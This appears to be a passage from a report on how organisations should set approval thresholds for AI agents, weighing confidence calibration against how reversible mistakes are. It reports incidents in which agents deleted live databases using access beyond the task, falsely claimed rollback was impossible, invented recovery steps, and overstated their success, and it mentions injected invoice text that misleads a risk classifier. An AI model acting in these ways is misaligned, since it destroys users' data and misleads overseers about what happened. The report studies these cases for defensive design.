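Alves and Vermeersch measured this using gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which they left unchanged throughout. The model answered 10,705 test questions. Almost all came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a passage given to the model. Another 164 came from TruthfulQA, where the model chooses among options that include common misconceptions. An automatic grader compared the model's answers with reference answers and marked 81% of the model's answers correct.

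They trained a probe and three metamodels on about 88,000 other questions, mostly from SQuAD. They compared these four methods with token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, the same model used as a judge, and Laya, a small open model built to return a probability for a yes-or-no question. For each method, they found the threshold at which accepted answers reached a target accuracy and recorded the coverage.

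| Method | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Metamodel (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Metamodel (XGBoost) | 0.80 | 0.27 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Metamodel (linear) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
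| Model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three methods with the lowest ECE automated almost nothing at 95% accuracy. The judge used only 13 distinct scores across all 10,705 answers, and stated confidence took only eight values, so a threshold could only accept or reject answers in large blocks. The probe resembled Skewed. Its scores were too low, but a simple rescaling cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing how it ranked the answers.

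The probe also made better use of reviewers. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it sent for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

These targets are average accuracies, whereas τ applies to each case. Lowering the probe's target from 97% to 95% automates another 24% of the answers, and the averages imply that about 92% of those extra answers are right. Lowering it from 95% to 90% automates another 23%, of which only about 77% can be right. If the desk's invoices behaved like these questions, the desk should set the target near 95% for recallable payments, where τ is 0.90. A 90% target would let through many payments worth checking. For unrecallable payments, where τ is 0.999, even a 97% target is far too low.

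Organisations have good reasons not to borrow these coverage figures. SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the test questions, so the results mostly describe one reading task. On the TruthfulQA questions alone, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.66 against 0.62), though 164 questions are too few to show which is better. The judge was also a very small model, and a larger one might do much better. Alves and Vermeersch left out agreement among samples because of its cost. Both work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and they have not released their code.

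### Larger models and agents

Larger models can do better when asked for their confidence, although the results vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time, came last at 0.367.

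ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and a model that was right that often and always stated 82.7% would have scored about 0.143. The gap between 0.143 and 0.103 suggests that its stated confidence carried some information about which answers were right.

Agents have done worse, at least on difficult programming work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished code and estimate its chance of success.

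| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate after review | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were too high and barely separated good code from bad. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC when they estimated success before work began, despite having less information. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may anchor the reviewer.

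Asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but roughly doubled the cost of a review. For GPT, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount. Rescaling the ordinary estimates brought the ECE down to 0.01, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates are close to Flat.

Asking several models was no safeguard either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

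*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found a similar bias in agents that work through a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

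They also tested models as judges. GLM-5.2 chose from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, and its choice worked for 64.6% of tasks in the easier of two benchmarks. The figure was 55.4% for the better of the two small models, and would have been 42% for random choice and 85% for a perfect judge. A stronger judge helps, but on this evidence it achieves only about half of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would.

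*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three ways of prompting agents for confidence all gave inflated scores. It concludes that such scores can rank cases but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues found that the scores are sometimes too unreliable even for ranking.

Training can make confidence scores more reliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for stating, at each step, a confidence close to the task's outcome. The agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in one simulated environment. Its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 on recorded runs from three environments.

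A much cruder formula, using only the step number and the length of the output, reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 and matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The trained confidence mostly reflected which tasks the agent would fail, and was weaker at separating good from bad attempts at the same task. On a payments desk, such a score might separate difficult invoices from easy ones but miss an occasional failure on a routine invoice.

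### Setting a threshold on held-out cases

To use a score, a desk needs payments whose true outcome it knows from later reconciliations or supplier complaints. A clerk's approval at the time is weaker evidence, because the clerk may have missed an error. The desk should use one set of these payments to recalibrate the scores and choose the threshold, and a separate set to check whether the threshold achieves the expected accuracy.

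The second set matters because a threshold can fit chance features of the sample used to choose it. Alves and Vermeersch tested this by splitting their questions into ten parts, choosing each threshold on nine and checking it on the tenth. The probe still met all its targets. The linear metamodel, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

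The held-out set also has to be large enough. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing n independent cases without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/e, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, the desk needs about 30 checked payments without an error, which it can collect in a day. A claim of 99.9% accuracy needs about 3,000 without an error, or about 4,740 if one of them is wrong.

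Only payments above the threshold count towards this total. A desk that handles 1,000 payments a month and automates 40% of them would take seven and a half months to reach 3,000.

Alves and Vermeersch chose their thresholds by the accuracy they reached on a sample, and they offer no finite-sample guarantee about the answers that come next. Conformal risk control does offer one. The desk picks a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises, for example 1 if the system automated a payment and got it wrong, and 0 otherwise. It then takes n held-out payments and uses the lowest threshold at which this condition holds, there and at every higher threshold:

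(automated errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

α is the highest error rate the desk will accept. With 1,000 held-out payments and α at 1%, the condition allows nine automated errors. The chance that the next payment is both automated and wrong is then at most 1%. This holds however bad the scores are, because worse scores raise the threshold, so fewer payments are automated.

The guarantee counts errors as a share of all payments, so if the desk automates only a fifth of them, a limit of 1% allows up to 5% of the automated ones to be wrong. It also holds only on average across the held-out samples the desk might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. This is why the method can accept a limit of 0.1% after only 999 cases without an error, while the rule of three requires about 3,000 for 95% confidence. A related method chooses the threshold through a series of statistical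 tests, which gives a bound with a stated level of confidence but usually needs more data.

Finally, the next payment has to come from the same mix of payments as the held-out ones. Lin and colleagues note that this assumption fails for the steps of a single agent run, because each step depends on the earlier ones.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates compound when an agent's job involves many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the result, the job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 50 steps, it succeeds about 61% of the time. For a 20-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to be right about 99.95% of the time.

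Real steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two scores gives 0.25. If both steps need heads, the true chance that both succeed is 0.5. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero.

The possible range is narrower for the 20-step job, which succeeds between 80% and 99% of the time. The chance of at least one error can't be lower than the 1% chance at any one step or higher than the sum of those chances, which is 20%. In a simulated household environment, Lin and colleagues found that successes tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' accuracies underestimated the agent's reliability. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will also succeed more often than that calculation predicts.

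Overconfidence has the opposite effect, which can easily be larger. If an agent estimates a 99% chance of success for each step but the true chance is 97%, the chance that 20 independent steps all succeed is about 54%.

It is safer to score the whole job and compare that score with the final outcome. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this using features of the entire run, such as how the model's confidence rises and falls between steps. Lin and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately at several points in a run. When they pooled the points, reasonable early results hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

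### Unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions

All of this evidence comes from past cases, and a threshold can fail when new cases differ. Alves and Vermeersch applied their finished probe to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, including biomedical questions and film plots. The model's own accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. The probe still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, down from 0.88. But among answers accepted at a threshold of 0.5, accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, which means the error rate more than doubled.

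Even with new thresholds chosen using the new answers, the probe could automate only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy, about a third of its earlier coverage. No other method exceeded 0.4%. The new questions were still about a passage of text, whereas a desk that moved its system from invoices to contracts would be making a much bigger change.

Conditions can also change while the paperwork looks the same. Suppose forgers begin to target the company's suppliers and triple the odds of an error at every score. A payment can still show a score of 0.999 on the clerk's screen, but its chance of being right is now about 0.997. If it cannot be recalled, its expected loss has risen from £4 to £12.

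A threshold tuned to one model's confidence scores may also be badly wrong for its replacement. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that four of the eight models they tested overestimated their accuracy on 75–92% of the case types, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimated theirs on most.

The desk therefore has to recheck its scores after launch, and should do so separately for different kinds of payment, since scores that are reliable on average can be unreliable for a particular supplier or group of people. A clerk should review some cases whatever their score. A first invoice from a new supplier, a changed bank account or an unfamiliar template may well score 0.999, but the desk has few similar past cases to check that score against.

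## What can be undone, at what cost and for how long

The payments desk has so far used an error loss, L, of £40 when the bank can recall the money and £4,000 when it cannot. The £40 figure is optimistic because it depends on someone noticing every mistake while a recall is still possible.

### The parts of reversibility

An organisation's ability to reverse a mistake depends on whether anyone can restore the former state, what that costs, how long the chance lasts, who has to act, and whether somebody will notice the error in time. A problem with any of these can make the mistake permanent. The table compares two hypothetical wrong payments of £4,000 that the system sends through the same bank on the same morning.

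| | A regular supplier, paid twice | A forger, using altered bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Can the money come back? | Yes, as a refund or a credit | Only while it is still in the forger's account |
| At what cost? | About £40 | About £40, if the recall works |
| For how long? | Months | Hours |
| Who has to act? | The supplier's accounts team | The forger's bank |
| Who will notice? | The supplier, or the clerk who reconciles the accounts | The real supplier, once its invoice is a month overdue |

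A rule that labelled both payments "recallable" would put the cost of each mistake at £40. That is about right for the double payment, but the forged one would cost nearly 100 times as much because the warning comes weeks after the money has gone.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse once their effects reach outside the organisation. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for rolling back agents' changes. He warned that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. The desk can delete its own draft payment, but it can only ask another bank to return the money once a payment has gone out.

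Formal definitions tend to cover only some of the five parts. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. By that definition, a payment is reversible even if recovering it takes two years of litigation. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that can revise work in progress, is closer to what a manager needs. It calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would cost too much.

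### Undoing and compensating

Undoing a mistake puts things back as they were, while compensating for it leaves the mistake in place and adds a second action to offset it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, gives examples of both. Clearing a checkbox ticked by mistake undoes the error if nobody has submitted the form. Sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification only compensates for it, since the recipients may already have read the first message and acted on it.

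The cost of compensating for a mistake should include any harm that remains. Suppose a correction costs the desk £5 to send, but one recipient in ten has already acted on the mistaken message and lost £100. The average cost is then £15 per recipient. In other cases, most of the harm remains. A company can replace a leaked password, but a thief who has already read the files it protected still knows what they contain. A job applicant who wins an appeal against a wrongful rejection may find that someone else has the job.

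Software engineers worked on how to undo multi-step processes long before they had AI agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the saga, a method from database research that splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that can undo its effects. Suppose the payments system reserves a budget, schedules a payment and notifies the supplier, and then finds that the invoice was a duplicate. It can work backwards by sending the supplier a correction, cancelling the payment and releasing the budget.

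Agents choose their steps as they go, so a programmer may not have written the compensating steps in advance. SagaLLM, a system that applies sagas to agents, uses a language model to find the inputs for each compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns that the model can hallucinate when it does this. An agent that paid the wrong account might then also cancel the wrong payment.

A mistake also gets harder to undo as other people and systems act on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents act at once, reversing one agent's work may mean coordinating with the others. If the warehouse system has already ordered more stock because an invoice showed as paid, someone has to cancel that order too.

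Resetting an agent does not reverse what it did. *Revisable by Design* notes that a developer can always cut an agent's context (the text it is working from) back to an earlier point, but can only partly roll back its changes to the outside world. For example, deleting the conversation in which an agent sent an email does not unsend the email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. Some of those 27 covered only restoring a stored fact, and mechanisms for reversing outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still.

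### Pricing an error that someone may catch

The desk can combine these parts in one formula for the error loss:

L = w·u + (1 − w)·H

Here w is the chance of catching the error in time, u is the cost of undoing it, and H is the full harm if it isn't caught in time. A payment counts as uncaught if the bank refuses the recall, even if the recall arrives in time. With w at 0.9, u at £40 and H at £4,000, the error loss is £36 + £400 = £436. With a perfect reviewer and the usual £4 check, the threshold τ is about 0.991, compared with 0.90 when the desk catches every error in time.

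| Chance of catching the error in time (w) | Error loss (L) | Threshold (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | £80 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | £436 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | £2,020 | 0.998 |
| 0 | £4,000 | 0.999 |

Most of the £436 comes from the one error in ten that nobody catches in time. Halving the cost of a recall would lower L by only £18, while raising w from 0.90 to 0.95 would lower it by £198. If the desk automates all 1,000 payments a month and ten are wrong, raising w to 0.95 would save £1,980 a month. If reconciling its accounts daily instead of monthly raised w that far, the desk could spend up to £1,980 a month on doing so.

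Small errors in estimating w can also change the decision. With a perfect clerk, the break-even loss for the average payment is £400, and L falls below that when w rises above about 0.91. The desk should therefore check the average payment if it catches 90% of errors in time, but not if it catches 92%.

The desk can estimate w as the share of known past errors that it found within the recall window. This estimate will be too high because it leaves out errors that nobody found. If the desk found 45 of 50 known errors in time, the estimate is 0.9. If another ten errors went unnoticed, the true figure is 45 out of 60, or 0.75, and L is £1,030. Auditing a random sample of old payments would give the desk some idea of how many errors it has missed.

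It should also estimate w separately for each type of error. If half of its errors are duplicates that it always catches in time, and half are forgeries that it catches 80% of the time, the average w is still 0.9, but L is £40 for the duplicates and £832 for the forgeries.

### What waiting is worth

The formula measures the loss from a mistake after the organisation has acted. An organisation that acts before it has to also gives up what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

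Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when later evidence might show that it was worth more untouched. They argued that irreversible development gives up the chance to use that evidence, and that this loss counts against developing even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory loses the option of waiting to see how the market develops, so the expected return has to cover the value of that option as well as the cost of building.

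Suppose, for example, that an action has a 0.7 chance of being right and gains the organisation 100 if it is. Waiting loses 5 but reveals whether the action is right, so the organisation will act only if it is.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then act only if right | 0.7 × 100 − 5 | 65 |
| Act now, if an error costs 200 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Act now, if an error can be undone for 10 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 | 67 |

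When an error costs 200, acting now has a positive expected value, but waiting has one that is 55 higher. A manager who asked only whether acting was worthwhile on average would miss this difference and approve the action. When an error costs only 10 to undo, waiting is slightly worse than acting.

Every row includes 0.7 × 100, so the choice depends on the other terms. Waiting is better when (1 − p) times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of waiting. This is the same comparison as in the threshold rule, with a delay in place of a clerk. In the example, waiting is better if an error costs more than about 17.

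Waiting helps only if it produces information. If the delay reveals half of the errors, waiting is worth 35, compared with 10 for acting now. If the delay reveals none, waiting is worth 5. The action must also still be worth taking after the delay. If the gain from a right action falls from 100 to 20 in the meantime, waiting is worth 9 even if it reveals every error. A payments desk is in this position when a supplier's early-payment discount is about to expire.

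Sometimes an organisation has to act to get the information it needs. If the invoice desk can undo mistakes cheaply, it may learn more about how its system handles a new supplier's invoices by processing a few of them than by waiting.

### How often the damage is permanent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often agents' mistakes are permanent. It collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and studied the consequences in the 207 that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described an unrecoverable loss (23% total, 17% partial), 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, such as restoring from backups, and 31% described damage that was easy to fix.

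Where the report made clear when users noticed the problem, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Those who never noticed typically had their credentials stolen without any visible sign, and security researchers reported the problem. Many losses must therefore have been permanent even though the user saw them immediately, because there was no copy to restore. Recovering files seems to depend mainly on whether the former state still exists, whereas undoing the harm from forged invoices depends on whether anyone notices in time.

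The agents did little to help. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing recovery steps.

These percentages come from public complaints, so they are a poor estimate of how often mistakes are permanent. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in ten seconds, which probably inflates the 40%. Users who never notice a problem cannot report it, which inflates the 83%.

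Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. This is compatible with the figure based only on accidents, because most actions do no harm. However, Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking its classifications against the underlying data by hand.

Claude also judged each call in isolation, so it could miss permanent damage caused by several actions together. Deleting a backup or overwriting the original does little damage while the other copy exists. An agent that does both has destroyed the file, although a classifier might reasonably mark each step as reversible. An unwanted email and an erased database also count equally in the 0.8%. An organisation would need a count for its own actions, weighted by H.

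### Making actions reversible

Reversibility is partly a design choice, so an organisation can often lower L without improving the AI system. The table lists some common methods.

| Method | How it works | At the payments desk | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The system prepares the action but does not carry it out | A payment sits in a queue until a clerk releases it | Lowers u, since a clerk can simply delete it |
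| Delayed sending | The action takes effect after a set time unless someone cancels it | The bank gets the instruction an hour later | Raises w |
| Soft deletion | The system hides the data first and erases it later | A deleted supplier record stays recoverable for 48 hours | Raises w |
| Snapshot | The system saves a copy of the current state | The desk saves its supplier list every night | Lowers u |
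| Staged release | A change applies to a small share of cases first | A new matching rule handles 5% of invoices for a week | Lowers H |

A delay raises w only if someone is likely to spot the mistake in that time. If the desk holds every payment for an hour but no clerk looks at the queue, the hold only slows payments.

IT Brew reports that CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, helped a cleaning company deploy an agent that reads job-completion forms and decides whether to update an existing record or add a new one. The agent might overwrite a good record and affect people's pay, so he added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer. An employee gets a notification and can undo a mistake. Avinash Rajeev of PwC, a consulting firm, recommended leaving critical tasks, such as deleting dormant accounts, to a fixed script. The script can save the original state in an "undo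 file", so a language model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

Zhong and colleagues built these ideas into a file system called YoloFS. When an agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the real file as it was until the user accepts the change. It also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS covers every file the agent can reach, including those outside the project it is working on, where 42% of the harm in the reports occurred. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, does not cover those outside files.

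The tests of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking program that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of those three, for example, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be part of the deployment. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes.

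The result supports letting users undo actions instead of constantly asking them for approval. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it, and its success rate was about the same (99% and 98%). But the 11 damaging tasks used projects of only 10 to 41 lines, where a missing file is easy to spot. A program also stood in for the user, so we don't know how many people would have caught the three mistakes that Claude accepted.

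YoloFS can't undo a read. An agent that has read a secret key may already have sent it elsewhere, so YoloFS can ask the user before allowing access to sensitive files. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* also requires explicit authorisation for any action whose effects can't be compensated for.

### Finding out whether the undo works

In July 2025, an agent built by Replit, whose service writes and runs software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin then wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated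 its answer, and that the company had since made the agent search the documentation.

Lemkin could have reversed the deletion all along, but he might have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive announced three changes to the product: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent plans without touching live code.

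Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and rely on an undo that doesn't exist. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test environment when it tried to fix a problem with login credentials without asking. It found an access token with much broader permissions than the task required, and with one command it erased the storage volume that held the database.

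Railway, which hosted the database, let customers undo some deletions. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to restore it. The agent had used the API, the interface for other programs, which deleted the volume immediately. Another customer had lost a volume earlier that month, and in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. A company that had tested undo on the website would have wrongly concluded that its agent's deletions were reversible too.

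Accounts of the damage differ. Techzine reported hours of disruption and said that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. But Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported an apparently complete restoration. Railway now delays API deletions by the same 48 hours. It also delays the deletion of backups, because the agent's command had made those look unavailable too.

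Even a complete restoration does not undo all the harm. PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct bookings by hand while they waited, and PocketOS depended on another company's staff to get its data back. Similarly, the engineer Alexey Grigorev needed help from Amazon's cloud support team after Claude Code erased his live course website (Fortune, 2026).

Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. Suppose a customer uses all three and an agent corrupts some records. If someone notices after three days, a daily backup can restore the records to within a day of the mistake. After ten days, the daily backups from before the mistake are gone, so the customer may have to use a weekly one and lose up to a week of earlier work. After five weeks, only a monthly backup from before the mistake is left, and the customer may lose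 up to a month of earlier work. After 89 days, no backup from before the mistake is left.

The most reliable way to establish u and the time limit is to rehearse a reversal. The organisation can create a dummy record, delete it using the agent's route and permissions, and time how long a different person takes to restore it. It should also check that test environments are isolated. Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

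## Rules that combine confidence and reversibility

The payments desk can now estimate how likely a proposal is to be right and what a mistake would cost, but it still needs a rule that software can apply to each payment. One option is to release any payment whose score exceeds the threshold 1 − c/L. Another is to sort payments into fixed tiers and require approval for every irreversible one, whatever its score. The two rules often give the same result, but only the threshold rule would release an irreversible payment with a very high score without a clerk's approval.

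### Scores that nobody can verify

The main reason to hold that payment is that a very high score is hard to verify. By the rule of three, the desk needs about 3/(1 − τ) error-free cases to back up a threshold of τ. With a perfect clerk, 1 − τ equals c/L, so the number of cases is

n ≈ 3L/c

| Error loss (L) | Threshold (τ) | Error-free cases needed | Time at 1,000 payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
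| £40 | 0.90 | 30 | About a day |
| £4,000 | 0.999 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| £400,000 | 0.99999 | 300,000 | 25 years |

Over 25 years the suppliers, the forgers and the AI system will all change, so the desk will never have good evidence for a score of 0.99999. If the desk counts only the confidence it can verify, the formula also favours asking. After n error-free cases, the desk can justify automation only where L is below nc/3, which is £4,000 after 3,000 cases.

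This caution can cost more than it saves. Suppose 200 payments a month can't be recalled, each with an L of £4,000 and a score of 0.9999. If the scores are right, the expected loss is 40p per payment, so a £4 check wastes £3.60, or £720 a month in total. If the true figure is 0.99, the expected loss is £40, and a clerk who catches every error saves a net £36 per payment. The checks are therefore worthwhile if the chance that the lower figure is true exceeds about 9%. A few hundred error-free payments would make 0.99 look unlikely, but forgers could still change their methods next month.

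### Categories that are too broad

A fixed rule can also do harm if its categories are too broad. Suppose that 200 of the desk's 1,000 monthly payments are unrecallable, and that 1% of both recallable and unrecallable payments are wrong. A clerk who checks only the unrecallable payments stops half of the errors among them. A clerk who has to check all 1,000 gets tired and stops only a tenth of the errors. These catch rates are illustrative.

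| Rule | Cost of checks | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | £0 | £8,320 | £8,320 |
| Approve unrecallable payments | £800 | £4,320 | £5,120 |
| Approve all payments | £4,000 | £7,488 | £11,488 |

Requiring approval for every payment costs more than requiring it for none, because the extra 800 checks prevent few losses and make the 200 important checks worse. A team that classes every payment as irreversible will get the result in the last row.

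### When waiting does the damage

Both rules treat holding a case as the safe option, which is wrong when a fraud is in progress. Suppose a thief seems to be emptying the company's account at £500 a minute, and the system estimates a 60% chance of fraud. A clerk takes 20 minutes to respond, and freezing the account by mistake would cost £200 in late payments and apologies.

If the system freezes the account at once, the expected loss is 0.4 × £200 = £80. If it waits for the clerk, the expected loss is 0.6 × £10,000 = £6,000. Freezing first is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 2% (200/10,200), so the system should freeze the account and then ask the clerk whether to lift the freeze.

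A fixed rule can handle this case if its author considers what could happen during the wait as well as what the action does. The freeze can be reversed, unlike a theft that happens during the wait. The choice is harder when both acting and waiting do lasting harm, for example when a supplier will cut off the power at noon unless a disputed payment arrives. The desk then has to compare the two expected losses or pay for a reviewer who can answer before noon.

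### The four combinations

Crossing confidence with reversibility gives four combinations. The table gives an example of each from the payments desk.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | A regular supplier's monthly invoice matches its order. The system pays, logs the payment and leaves a sample for audit. | A large transfer abroad matches a signed contract. The system prepares it and a clerk approves it, or the desk delays it so that someone can still cancel. |
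| **Low confidence** | The system can't tell which department should handle a supplier's query. It makes its best guess, and staff forward the query if the guess is wrong. | An urgent email asks for payment to a new account. A clerk decides from the original documents, after phoning the supplier. |

Low confidence alone is a poor reason to ask. If forwarding a misdirected query costs £1 and the system is only 60% sure, the expected loss is 40p, a tenth of the cost of a check. Whenever L is smaller than c, the formula gives a negative threshold, so asking is never worthwhile. A recallable payment with the same score has an expected loss of £16, four times the cost of a check, so asking is worthwhile.

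The urgent email calls for "advise only" rather than "ask first", though some organisations may prefer to bar the system from handling new accounts at all.

For the large transfer, a sensible compromise is to let reversibility set the minimum level of review. A low confidence score can then add review, but a high score can't reduce it below that minimum. The desk can lower the minimum for a narrow class of payments once it has enough verified cases, and raise it again if conditions change. The formula still helps in deciding where the tiers should begin and which reversible cases to check.

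### Published tier schemes

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions go ahead while the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval before they run. An automated filter first blocks anything that breaks a fixed policy, so reviewers see mostly ambiguous cases.

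A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sets stricter rules for security. Only read-only operations can run without human approval. A low-risk change needs one reviewer, while financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The page warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping, but under its baseline a clerk would have to review all 1,000 of the desk's payments.

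AWS suggests relieving the pressure by letting a reviewer approve a specific pattern once, so that later actions matching it go through without another request. The desk might, for example, allow a monthly rent payment of up to £2,000 to the landlord's existing account. AWS advises tying each standing approval to a particular command, set of parameters or resource, and excluding higher-risk actions or asking for fresh confirmation at intervals. It rules out standing approvals for a whole type of operation.

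AWS also advises against letting a language model make the final decision on an action's tier if that model reads the same untrusted content as the agent. A forged invoice could contain text that causes the model to label the payment low-risk. Fixed rules should set the tier instead, based on the type of action and signals such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. Neither page recommends a calibrated confidence score, so these signals have to substitute for one.

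If no reviewer responds in time, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking suits a payment to a new account, but it would be a mistake to block the freeze in the fraud example, so the desk should choose a default for each tier.

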